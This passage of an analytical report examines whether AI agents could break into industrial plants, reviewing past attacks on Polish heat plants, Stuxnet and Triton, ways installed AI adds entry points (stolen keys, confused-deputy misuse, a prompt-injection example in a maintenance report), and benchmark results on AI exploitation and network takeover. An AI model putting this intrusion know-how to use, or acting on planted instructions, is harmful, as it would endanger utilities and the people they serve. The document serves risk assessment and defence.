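The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that both sites used. A controller at the plant still had its default password. The attackers explored for about a week, then returned four days later, stopped several PLCs and set new passwords to lock the operators out. The turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

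Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded saved copies of their programs while the attackers were still on the network, and customers kept their heat and electricity. The attackers had also tried to reach some motor drives through the wrong network port, probably because they had not explored thoroughly enough. The plant first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance.

In the Polish case, a language model probably wrote one function in a data-wiping program that the attackers used against a manufacturing company that day. The function was meant to save time but was slower than simply overwriting each file. CERT Polska found a different program at the energy sites.

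### Engineered effects and crude disruption

Three of these attacks depended on software designed to change how particular industrial equipment behaved or to disable its protection. Stuxnet worked, the 2016 attack caused an hour's blackout but its most dangerous part failed, and Triton exposed the attackers. All three required specialist knowledge that few hackers have, and the two failures came from technical mistakes the attackers did not catch in time.

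Stopping equipment often took much less. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant did not need to know how to run a turbine, since switching off the PLCs was enough. At the wind and solar farms, they could repeat the same few actions because so many sites had the same devices and default passwords. Green and colleagues had expected simple attacks on common devices to spread like this. This is evidence for the irrelevance argument's third premise, but only where attackers want brief disruption.

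Preparation time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Attackers had access to the large Polish plant for months with no known physical effect, but 11 days of access to the smaller one led to an outage. Simple attacks can also cause harm. Kaspersky's overview mentions a cyberattack in Køge, Denmark, that led to a ruptured water main. It also reports that attackers breached waterworks in five Polish towns in 2025 and, in some cases, reached the control systems and could change equipment settings. A built-in protection stopped another attempt that year at a Swedish thermal power plant.

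None of the attackers in the table kept control of a process while its staff were trying to stop them. Stuxnet came closest, manipulating the centrifuges for long periods, but it relied on the operators not knowing about it. Once people in Ukraine and Poland realised something was wrong, they could usually restore service within hours or days. An AI with closed-loop command of a waterworks would have continuing control of a kind no attacker in the table achieved, and the operators would expect the AI to be there.

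The sample is small and probably incomplete. Staff at two of the plants first mistook an attack for an ordinary fault, and CERT Polska investigated the smaller heat plant only because it knew of similar events that day. Other plants may have recorded successful attacks as breakdowns. Public evidence also can't show how many governments have gained access to plants and chosen not to use it.

### Would an AI face the same limits?

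Human attackers had limited time and expertise, and an AI might have far more of both. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) points out that people who know both industrial systems and hacking are scarce. A government that wanted to attack a hundred different plants in the way Stuxnet attacked Natanz would struggle to find enough of them. An AI with both skills could make up the shortage by running copies of itself.

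An AI could also start gathering information about a plant before breaking in. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) describes how a model could combine manuals, job adverts and procurement notices into a profile of the plant's likely equipment and working practices. This profile might be more accurate than the defenders' own. The tests by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model could fill in some of the missing details after gaining access.

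This reply is strongest where past attacks failed because the attackers lacked ordinary skill. A capable AI would probably notice an address written in the wrong order, or a targeting check that made a program delete itself. It could also know from textbooks what liquid does to a refrigeration compressor. If such mistakes and ignorance explain most of the failures, past attacks are a poor guide to what an AI could do.

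Other parts of the work would be harder to speed up. Public documents may reveal which controllers a waterworks bought, but not that an engineer rewired one of them last year. Stuxnet's makers reportedly needed real centrifuges for their tests. An AI could sometimes use a simulation instead, if it knew enough about the plant to build an accurate one. Otherwise it would have to experiment on the plant itself, where an error like the one in Triton could stop the process and lead engineers to investigate.

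## The view that putting AI in plants makes intrusion easier

An intruder could skip much of this learning by taking over an AI system the operator had already installed. Such a system has a working connection to the plant, labelled readings and, in some cases, permission to send commands. The irrelevance argument and the reply to it both treat authorised control and intrusion as alternatives, and disagree about whether an AI without one could use the other instead. A third view is that the two are linked, because giving one AI a role in a plant makes it easier for someone else, human or AI, to break in.

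If this view is correct, withholding authorised control does more good than the irrelevance argument implies. That argument depends on an AI's chance of breaking into a waterworks staying the same whatever the utility authorises. But connecting an AI to the pumps may raise that chance, and a utility can avoid the increase by declining to do so. Most of the reasoning behind this view comes from government security agencies, which wrote to help operators install AI safely and did not discuss the irrelevance argument.

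### New connections

If a waterworks uses a cloud AI to plan its pumping, the level readings have to leave the plant network. If the AI also changes the set points, its instructions have to come back in. An intruder might use either connection, though the inbound one is far more dangerous. CISA and its partners warn particularly about AI that adds "new, remotely accessible, internet-exposed attack paths". They also note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work, so an operator could add a connection by replacing an old device.

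Companies have commercial reasons to add more links. The consultancy EY argues that oil and gas companies get less value from AI by keeping control networks separate from corporate ones, although it wants them to open the boundary in a controlled way. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Manufacturing* (2026), 96% of manufacturers said that wireless connectivity was critical to success with AI. Cisco sells network equipment, and the figure reflects what manufacturers want rather than how securely they build their networks. Even an ordinary data link can let attackers in, as one did at the smaller Polish heat plant.

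### Stolen keys and misused permissions

An AI that changes set points often has to prove it is authorised, typically with a secret key that works like a password. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, warns that attackers can steal these keys when organisations never change them, share them among several AI agents or protect them poorly. A thief can then give the same orders as the AI. Monitoring software may not detect this, because it looks for unusual behaviour and the AI gives such orders every day.

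An attacker can also misuse an AI's permissions without stealing anything. In one of the agencies' invented examples, a company gives an AI agent broad access to its computers to install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider had no right to delete the logs. Security researchers call this a "confused deputy". Agents built on language models are especially vulnerable because they can mistake text in an email or document for an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. At a waterworks, somebody could hide an instruction in a contractor's maintenance report telling the agent to lower a set point.

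The agencies were mainly concerned with office systems. In a plant, the danger depends on how the controllers handle commands. If a PLC obeys any correctly formed message, an intruder who is already on the control network gains little from the AI's key. The key is more useful to an intruder if it works from outside the plant, or if the operator has set up authentication for commands.

### Process data in one place

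An attacker on Green and colleagues' test plant had to combine information from several places. AI projects tend to gather such information in one place, because a model needs complete and consistent data. CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use the gathered data to cause "a more targeted engineering impact". They are most worried about network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings normally lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may preserve some of the information.

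Some AI agents also need a list that matches names to equipment. Control Design's *What is model context protocol?* describes software that sits between a language model and a PLC and translates a plain-language request into the addresses the controller uses. An intruder who copied its settings would learn which address belonged to which pump, a detail that the agents in *PLCBench* had to discover by experiment. Zhou and colleagues also found that richer process data made their agents' attacks more likely to succeed.

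This mechanism does the most to weaken the argument that process knowledge protects plants. It also applies to an AI that has no control over equipment, if the data is stored on a poorly defended office network. The increase in risk may be small at a plant whose data historian already holds years of labelled readings, and larger where an AI project adds diagrams, manuals and engineers' notes.

### Vendors that serve many plants

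An AI vendor's access to many plants could help an attacker coordinate a national attack. GovAI considered coordination the main constraint on such an attack. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024) names Marathon Petroleum, HF Sinclair, Citgo and Oxbow Calcining among the operators working with one such vendor, Imubit. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists work with the data-centre companies CoreWeave, Applied Digital and Aligned.

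These lists show that companies share vendors, but not that the vendors can log in to their customers' plants. If a vendor's software runs on site with no remote connection, an attacker inside the vendor might have to hide something in an update and wait for each customer to install it. A permanent connection would make the attack much faster. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to ask whether a vendor can work on the premises, or without continuous access to its cloud. They also want contracts that state where vendors host their models and let the operator switch AI features off.

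### Staff who stop checking

Staff have often ended attacks on plants by noticing that something was wrong and taking over by hand. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI could miss safety information that the AI has missed, and could lose the skills to run equipment manually. False alarms from an AI can also distract them.

Companies can remove human approval even when nobody is careless. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed an AI that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) says operators reported that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted similar savings without the manual work, and Google let the AI control the cooling directly.

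Many plants already have little capacity to operate manually. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. This suggests that an operator who had to disconnect a compromised AI might struggle if the repair took more than two days, though it doesn't show that AI caused the shortage of manual capacity.

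Staff may also trust AI to write the PLC's program. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes tests in which code from GPT-4 and similar models often failed to compile or lacked safety components. Prompt injection sometimes inserted unsafe commands into the code. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, which could make engineers less likely to check for commands an attacker has planted.

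### What CISA and its partners recommend

The nine agencies' December 2025 advice covers most of these mechanisms. The agencies recommend that the plant push out only the readings or summaries the AI needs, preferably through a one-way transfer to an intermediate store that the operator audits, so that the AI does not become a permanent path to the controllers.

If an AI only advises, they suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. If it updates the control logic itself, they want points at which a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. They want people involved because a fault in an active AI can grow before operators notice it, and because people who keep making decisions stay in practice for an emergency. They also advise training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including separate sensors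 and their own senses, for example by walking over to look at the tank at the waterworks.

Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before the plant returns to conventional automation. Their emergency plans should also include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, because adding it creates new ways for the plant to fail. The agencies want logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines, which would help investigators trace its commands.

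This advice rests on engineering judgement, and the agencies do not estimate how much any measure reduces the chance of an intrusion. Many companies may not be following it. In *Manufacturing insights* (2026), a survey by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton, 62% of manufacturers were focusing AI on their operations, but only 7% had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident.

### How much control operators grant today

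Some companies have given AI direct control of equipment. The best-documented case is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators of one tower used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company and its supplier, Yokogawa, gave this job to an AI that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

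The AI then ran the tower for 35 days in early 2022 without anyone taking over, and it has since controlled the tower in routine production for more than four years. ENEOS reported that the AI used about 40% less steam than manual control. The company kept fixed limits on the AI's commands, left the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns in place, and let operators switch the AI off. Yokogawa sponsored the article, so the account is not independent, but it is unusually specific.

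Yokogawa has also installed several coordinated AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the agents directly control the removal of acidic gases and work alongside the plant's existing safety functions. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) reports savings of 10 to 15% in both steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases.

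Other deployments cover more equipment. The refining journal PTQ (2025) describes Imubit's closed-loop AI as running sitewide at the Big West refinery. Imubit, the vendor, says in *AI first optimization and control* that the AI writes to the plant's existing control software and that operators can take over at any time.

These cases show that closed-loop command is in commercial use, but not how common it is. S&P Global (2026) surveyed utilities and oil and gas companies about the AI projects they had funded in the past year. The companies intended about a quarter of the projects to act without human intervention, and another 25% to do so under set conditions. The survey included office uses such as summarising documents, so many of these projects may never send a command to a machine.

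### How far the added risk depends on design

An AI that advises the waterworks through a one-way link adds little exposure. An attacker who took it over could steal the data or give bad advice, but could not use the link to reach the PLC. The third view is therefore too broad if it means any AI in a plant makes intrusion much easier. It is most convincing for an AI that receives instructions from outside and can write to controllers, especially if one vendor has the same access to many sites.

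Even then, the added risk depends on what the AI replaced. An AI that replaces a supervisory computer and uses the same connection and permissions may give an intruder hardly any new options.

It also matters where the operator enforces the limits. Google's cooling AI ran in the cloud and sent instructions to each data centre every five minutes, but a control system on site checked them against its own limits before acting. An attacker who hijacked the cloud AI would still have faced those local checks. If only the AI's own software enforced the limits, an attacker who stole the AI's key could ignore them.

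The ENEOS and Aramco systems are specialised controllers, unlike the language-model agents that worry the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. A controller that reads only temperatures and flows takes in no text, such as emails, so prompt injection is not a concern, though an attacker could still feed it false readings. The simulators that Yokogawa built to train these systems are another possible weakness, because a stolen one could save attackers much of the work of rehearsing an attack.

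Some AI deployments make intrusion harder because they can spot unusual activity on a plant network. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), a security executive says AI can also help protect equipment so rare that nobody has designed defences for it. The threat of intrusion may therefore lead operators to authorise more AI. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition, calls on the US government to support AI defences in plants. Some of these defences need considerable power over the equipment. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AI agent that monitors network traffic and decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. An attacker who could trick that agent might stop the process without sending a command to a PLC.

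## Whether AI agents can break into the networks around a plant

An AI that no operator has installed has to break into a plant by itself, unless it finds an installed AI to hijack. The irrelevance argument's first premise is that a capable AI could break into most plants. Exposed controllers and default passwords make this easy at some plants. At a better-run waterworks, intruders usually have to start on the office network and cross several layers to reach the controllers. Most of the evidence on whether AI can do this comes from tests on ordinary software and simulated company networks.

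### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and crossing a network

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can misuse. Finding one at the waterworks might mean noticing that the billing server crashes when it receives an unusually long customer name. Exploiting it means writing an input that makes the server run the intruder's program instead of crashing. The intruder then controls one computer in the billing department. Reaching the pumps means chaining together many more steps, such as finding a password on the billing server that also works on an engineer's laptop, and then searching that laptop for a route into the buffer zone.

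Researchers can measure discovery by counting the flaws that a model finds and the software's makers confirm. In exploitation benchmarks, they usually give the model a known flaw and check how much control it gains. Capture-the-flag challenges are small puzzles in which the model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. To test chaining, researchers use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must work its way from one machine to the next.

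*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Finding many new flaws therefore doesn't show that an AI could cross a network.

An intruder does not always need a flaw to exploit, either. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

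### Finding flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company kept it from general release but let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software through its Project Glasswing programme. Defenders have since reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK government.

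The number of repairs has also grown. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports remarks by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He said AI was speeding up both discovery and repair. His totals do not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people, and many of the flaws may be of little use to an attacker.

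OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model the company released in September 2026, provides more direct evidence. During a test of its ability to exploit known flaws, the model found and used two that nobody had reported before, known as zero-day vulnerabilities. In another test, it had to work out what programs do without seeing their source code. It solved 88% of these tasks at the first attempt, compared with 56% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This skill could be useful for attacking industrial equipment, since manufacturers often keep their source code private.

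Faster software fixes help plants less than they help offices, because plants keep old equipment in use and may have to stop the process to install an update. Meanwhile, the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. An AI that could exploit only flaws with published fixes might therefore still have plenty of targets in industry.

### Turning a known flaw into control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested this ability on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, Lee and Brumley gave the model the fix, a short description of the flaw, and up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and then one action. V8 is a difficult target because Google has added many defences to it, and Lee and Brumley left them all on.

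The researchers divided exploitation into 16 achievements on five levels, rather than recording only success or failure. At the lowest level, the model gets the browser to run the faulty code. Next it triggers the flaw, often causing a crash. It then gains limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage, and at the fourth level it escapes the sandbox. At the top level, it takes control of what the program does next and makes it run code the attacker chooses. Automatic checks used random values that changed on every attempt, so a model could not pass by guessing or by claiming success.

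The eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often cause a crash, but rarely got much further. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, escaped the sandbox. It did so on a single flaw, and ran code of its choosing there only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran code of its choosing on 18 of the 41 flaws. Lee and Brumley concluded that building exploits against well-defended software was an emerging ability of the most advanced models.

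Their May 2026 results were out of date within months. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, both without the safeguards that normally restrict them. OpenAI was concerned that the models' training data might have included these older flaws, so it built a new version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

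The drop suggests that familiarity with the old flaws may have helped GPT-6 Astra get a perfect score on them, although the new flaws may have been harder. The 39% is probably the better guide to how often it could exploit a flaw soon after the software's maker had published a fix. Plants that install updates years late are also exposed to older flaws, for which the higher score may be more relevant.

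Another benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), covers 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of them. This is surprising because OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes ExploitBench as the harder task, with more defences enabled and less information about each flaw. Differences in the time allowed and the greater variety of software in ExploitGym may each explain some of the gap. A model that does well on one browser engine will not necessarily do as well on the mixture of programs in a company's network.

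Testers have also reached different conclusions about the best-defended software. OpenAI says experts found that GPT-6 Astra, without its safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to take control of hardened browsers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but it reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", which has no fixed threshold.

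All these results concern the computers through which an attacker could reach a plant's controllers more than the controllers themselves. Operators' screens and engineering workstations often run on ordinary operating systems, so an AI that can exploit those systems could get past some of the barriers between the office network and the plant's equipment.

### AISI's estimates of how fast AI is improving

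AISI tracks hacking ability over time by estimating the length of the tasks that models can complete without help. It gives models self-contained hacking tasks and defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which AISI calculates that it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

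In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The first rate means almost threefold growth in a year, and the second almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model moved the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on one unusual result.

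Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so the tests could no longer measure either model's limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and it says this cap understates what the models can do. It did not know whether the two results marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

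The estimates are good evidence that AI hacking ability grew quickly up to early 2026. They are less useful for judging whether an AI could break into the networks around a plant, because an eight-hour puzzle on one system does not require the AI to move from one system to another.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether AI agents can break into a company network. It simulates a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, with some steps on ordinary IT systems.

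In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expected that a larger allowance would have helped. An earlier comparison of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, had found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor added a roughly constant amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

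Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT part, so the computers in front of the plant were still an obstacle to the best model available in April 2026. AISI pointed out that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that a later version of an existing model can bring a large jump in ability without a new model release.

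Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The models began with access to the network, and AISI's designers had placed a series of weaknesses for them to find. Nobody tried to stop the models, and they were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but could not tell how the model would do against strong defences.

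This result is still worrying for small utilities, because a small waterworks with neglected security may look a lot like The Last Ones. Initial access could also come from someone else's attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by building on progress a different model had already made against the same target.

### Zero Energy

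In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range it had designed to be much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI worked on the range for five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design.

The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its main defences: the corporate, management and research systems were separate from one another, administrators had a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and security software protected the individual machines. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. They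 started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI told them the goal but not how to reach it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. OpenAI's successive flagship models had gone from never solving it to solving it every time.

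The models also worked in ways that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by finding the weaknesses that the designers had left. They formed theories about how the defended services behaved, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. This is evidence that AI agents can do more than follow well-known methods, which weakens one good reason to expect them to fail against a carefully run company.

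OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level. Zero Energy resembles the second condition fairly closely.

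#### How far the result applies to real networks

AISI ran the models without their safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect to repeat these attacks with the public versions. Safeguards offer less protection against attackers who use open-weight models. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were only 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, a gap that later narrowed.

A more serious limit is that nobody was defending the network. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alerts, disconnected a machine or changed a password. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it did not work well on the simulated computers. The systems also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

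AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. But a mistake in the router's settings let them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach the protected services directly. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that these models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can get that foothold from the internet.

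Other features may have made Zero Energy harder to break into than a real company. It had no staff for an attacker to trick and no forgotten old computers. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies depend on for logins and security. According to Zorz, AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could also have improved the models' results.

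GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but they all took place on the same network, so we can't tell from them how many other companies' networks it could enter. The cost is easier to generalise. If a hundred similar networks each took the median amount, the model usage would cost about $17,000 in total. Money would then be a very small obstacle to the national attack that GovAI considered. However, defenders who caught one intrusion might warn the other sites.

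Zero Energy was also an office network. Controlling its research computers might be comparable to controlling a utility's business systems, in which case an attacker would still have to get through the buffer zone and into the plant network.

### Attacks outside the tests

Attackers have started to use AI agents against real organisations, mostly for simpler work than Zero Energy required. In early November 2026, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Later that month, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

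The NCSC added that the agents exploited no new weaknesses, and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This could be bad for plants, because many of their weaknesses are old and well known. An attacker doesn't need a model that can defeat V8 to try default passwords at a thousand waterworks. The NCSC's account relies on incidents that organisations noticed and reported, so it may miss more skilful intrusions.

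### A test of entry to a defended plant

AISI's ranges don't yet show whether an AI could get from the internet to the controllers of a well-defended plant. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment but has weak defences, and Zero Energy has strong defences but doesn't include a plant.

In a convincing test, the AI would start outside the network, with no login and no accidental route past the router. It would have to enter the office network and cross a buffer zone like those at good plants, and the designers would not plant a way through. The range would also include the connections that real utilities depend on, such as a vendor's remote access, because a network without them would be unrealistically hard to enter. The AI would pass if it reached a computer from which it could send commands to the controllers and kept that access for a set period.

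Trained defenders should be on duty throughout testing, with the authority to disconnect machines. RAND has called for tests that include active defenders, and AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges. Defenders could change the results considerably. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. An AI that had to avoid attention might also take much longer than the 15.4 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching.

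The testers would have to repeat the exercise on several plants with different layouts before the results could support a claim about "most" plant networks. They should also include some ordinary, poorly maintained sites, because an AI that failed against the best-defended plant might still get into a small waterworks whose only security expert works part-time.

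## Whether AI agents can handle industrial protocols and hardware

An AI that got through the buffer zone at a waterworks would find equipment very different from the computers it had broken into. The irrelevance argument's second premise is that a capable AI could learn to use this equipment by interacting with it. That means exchanging messages with the devices and, if ordinary messages are not enough, exploiting flaws in them. Researchers tested both abilities in 2026, and the results ranged from almost complete success to a ruined controller.

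### Why hacking skill may not transfer

Attacking OT takes specialist knowledge and effort, which has long discouraged many hackers. Security experts told Alspach that AI is quickly lowering this barrier. But there are reasons to expect language models to struggle with OT too.

When a web server rejects a request, it usually returns an error message that an AI can use to improve its next attempt. An industrial device may return only a numeric code, or nothing. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) points out that most tests of AI hacking use systems that return informative errors. Language models also learn mainly from text on the web, which contains relatively little about industrial protocols. Some manufacturers' protocols are proprietary and have no public documentation, including the one the Triton attackers had to work out for themselves.

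Many industrial devices lack the features that hackers normally rely on. An intruder on an office computer can open a command line, look through the files and install programs. A small field device may be "bare-metal", with no command line or file system, only a single program running on a chip with less memory than one photograph takes up. An intruder can do little with such a device except send it messages and watch how it responds.

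That program, the firmware, is often old, and manufacturers seldom publish its source code. On an ordinary computer, a researcher can use a debugger to pause a program and inspect its memory. This is often impossible on a PLC, so it is hard to tell why an exploit failed. However, simple devices usually lack defences such as the sandbox in Google's V8, which helps attackers.

Sabin notes that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial systems, so even a failed attack might interrupt an essential service. An AI that learns by trying many variations could therefore shut down equipment, such as a pump, while working out how it operates.

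### Reading a substation and changing it

Keppler and his co-authors at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested how well AI agents handle the protocols in a digital substation. A substation changes the voltage of electricity and routes it through the grid. In a digital one, protective relays and other devices communicate over a network using the IEC 61850 standard.

The researchers wrote 81 tasks. In 30 of them, the agent had to answer questions about configuration files, such as how many protective devices the substation had. In another 30, it analysed recordings of network traffic. The other 21 used a live emulated device, which was software that behaved like the real equipment. Some of these only required the agent to inspect the device, while others required it to change something, such as the state of a circuit breaker. A separate program checked whether the device had changed,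 so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

The researchers tested five models three times each. They also compared runs in which the agent had to type its own commands with runs in which it had tools for the substation's protocols. The tools formatted each message and returned the device's response in a form the model could easily read.

| Model | Configuration files, no special tools | Live tasks, no special tools | Live tasks, special tools |
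|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

Without the tools, every model did better at reading configuration files than at the live tasks. The models could handle the standard's vocabulary but had trouble using it over several steps. They often tried to change read-only values, and some repeated the same action when the device gave an unfamiliar answer or didn't answer.

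The tools helped the two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, the most. Their success on live tasks rose from about a quarter or a third to more than four fifths. The tools did not specify what to change, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in composing correct messages. Once someone has written such tools, they could work at many substations that follow the same standard.

Keppler and colleagues made the live tasks easier than a real intrusion in other ways. In one example, the instructions gave the agent the device's address and said the agent already had permission to read and write. The emulated device ran open-source software, which may follow the standard more closely than a manufacturer's firmware does. Opening a breaker in the test changed only a value in a program. It did not affect any flow of electricity, and no other relay or operator reacted.

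### Crashing a device and controlling it

An intruder who can send valid commands may not need to exploit the device. Exploitation becomes more useful if the device verifies who is sending commands, or if the intruder wants to do something the device's normal commands do not allow. Two studies tested whether AI agents can exploit such devices, one using emulated devices and the other a real PLC.

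#### Bare-metal devices

*APIOT* (ElZemity, Arief and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on small, emulated bare-metal devices. In each run, an agent had to find the vulnerable devices on a network, exploit them, block its own attack and confirm that the block worked. It had basic tools for building messages but no ready-made exploits, so it had to work out which messages would work as attacks.

The study consisted of 290 runs. In the 70 main runs, the agent used MiniMax M2.5 and completed the whole task 63 times (90%). It usually first tried an exploit within five actions. All seven failures came from one combination of protocol and network, in which the target sat behind two intermediate machines. The agent crashed the first device, then stalled when it had to work out how to reach the next.

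Another 150 runs compared five models and had an overall success rate of 85.3%.

| Model | Guided, simple protocol | No hints, same protocol | Guided, multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
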